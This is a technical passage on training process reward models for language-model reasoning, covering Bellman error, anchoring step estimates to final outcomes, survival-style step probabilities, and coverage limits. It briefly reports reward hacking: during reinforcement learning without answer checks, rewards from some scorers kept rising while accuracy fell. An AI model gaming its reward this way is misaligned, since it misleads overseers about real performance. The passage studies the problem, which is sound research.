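Fujimoto and colleagues still find the Bellman error useful in some cases. When the data come from the policy being evaluated, a small average Bellman error limits the value error, and the two were strongly correlated among networks trained by the same method.

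### Anchoring the series to the final outcome

The scorer that always gives 0.70 no longer has zero error once training compares the last estimate with the outcome. The final TD error is 0.3 on the half of traces that succeed and −0.7 on the half that fail. The average is −0.2 because every estimate is 0.2 too high. Training on outcomes corrects the last estimate, and training neighboring estimates to agree then corrects the earlier ones, working back toward the start.

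Small average residuals also limit how wrong the estimates can be. The outcome has no error, so the error at any point equals the sum of the average residuals from there to the end, with the sign reversed. If each of 20 remaining steps has an average residual of at most 0.02 in magnitude, the estimate can be off by at most 0.4. Small residuals can still add up to a large error if they all have the same sign.

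The best evidence that anchoring helps comes from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. For each step, its PRM estimates the probability that the step breaks a sound trace and the probability that it repairs a faulty one. If a trace has a 0.9 chance of being sound and the next step has a 0.1 chance of breaking it and a 0.2 chance of repairing it, the new chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Since each estimate is computed from the one before, the loss on the final outcome can adjust the estimates for every step. When the researchers blocked this loss from reaching the earlier steps but left the calculation unchanged, accuracy in guided search fell from 72.2 to 65.5 percent and the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 61.8. Accuracy when choosing among finished attempts fell only from 74.4 to 73.9 percent.

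*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) ties the steps to the outcome by multiplying per-step probabilities. Its scorer predicts h(t), the probability that step t makes the trace go wrong, given that the trace was sound before that step. Multiplying the values of 1 − h up to step t gives S(t), the probability that the trace is still sound.

Training raises S at the last step for right answers, lowers it for wrong ones, and teaches the scorer to locate the first error. The reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), which equals log S(t) − log S(t − 1), so it is again a difference between successive estimates. The scorer predicts h(t) directly, so the reward does not depend on subtracting two noisy numbers. Unlike a value estimate, S can never rise, so the method cannot reward a step that recovers from an earlier error.

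When Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without checking answers, the rewards from other scorers kept rising while accuracy fell. Their own scorer was less prone to this problem, and training with it worked as well as training with checked answers. It was only modestly better at choosing among finished attempts. Given 128 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B at each MATH problem, it picked a right answer 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for an ordinary process reward model.

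Anchoring cannot correct estimates for text unlike anything in the training data, which is Fujimoto and colleagues' second problem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's guarantee for learning from final rewards depends on coverage for a similar reason. The difficulty grows during reinforcement learning, because a value depends on how the model would continue, and training changes that. A partial solution may have a value of 0.60 under the old model and 0.80 under the new one, so estimates anchored to the old model's outcomes become outdated even if they were exact. In Nikulkov's PPO experiment, a frozen scorer worked about as well as one that kept learning, but the run lasted only one pass through the training prompts.
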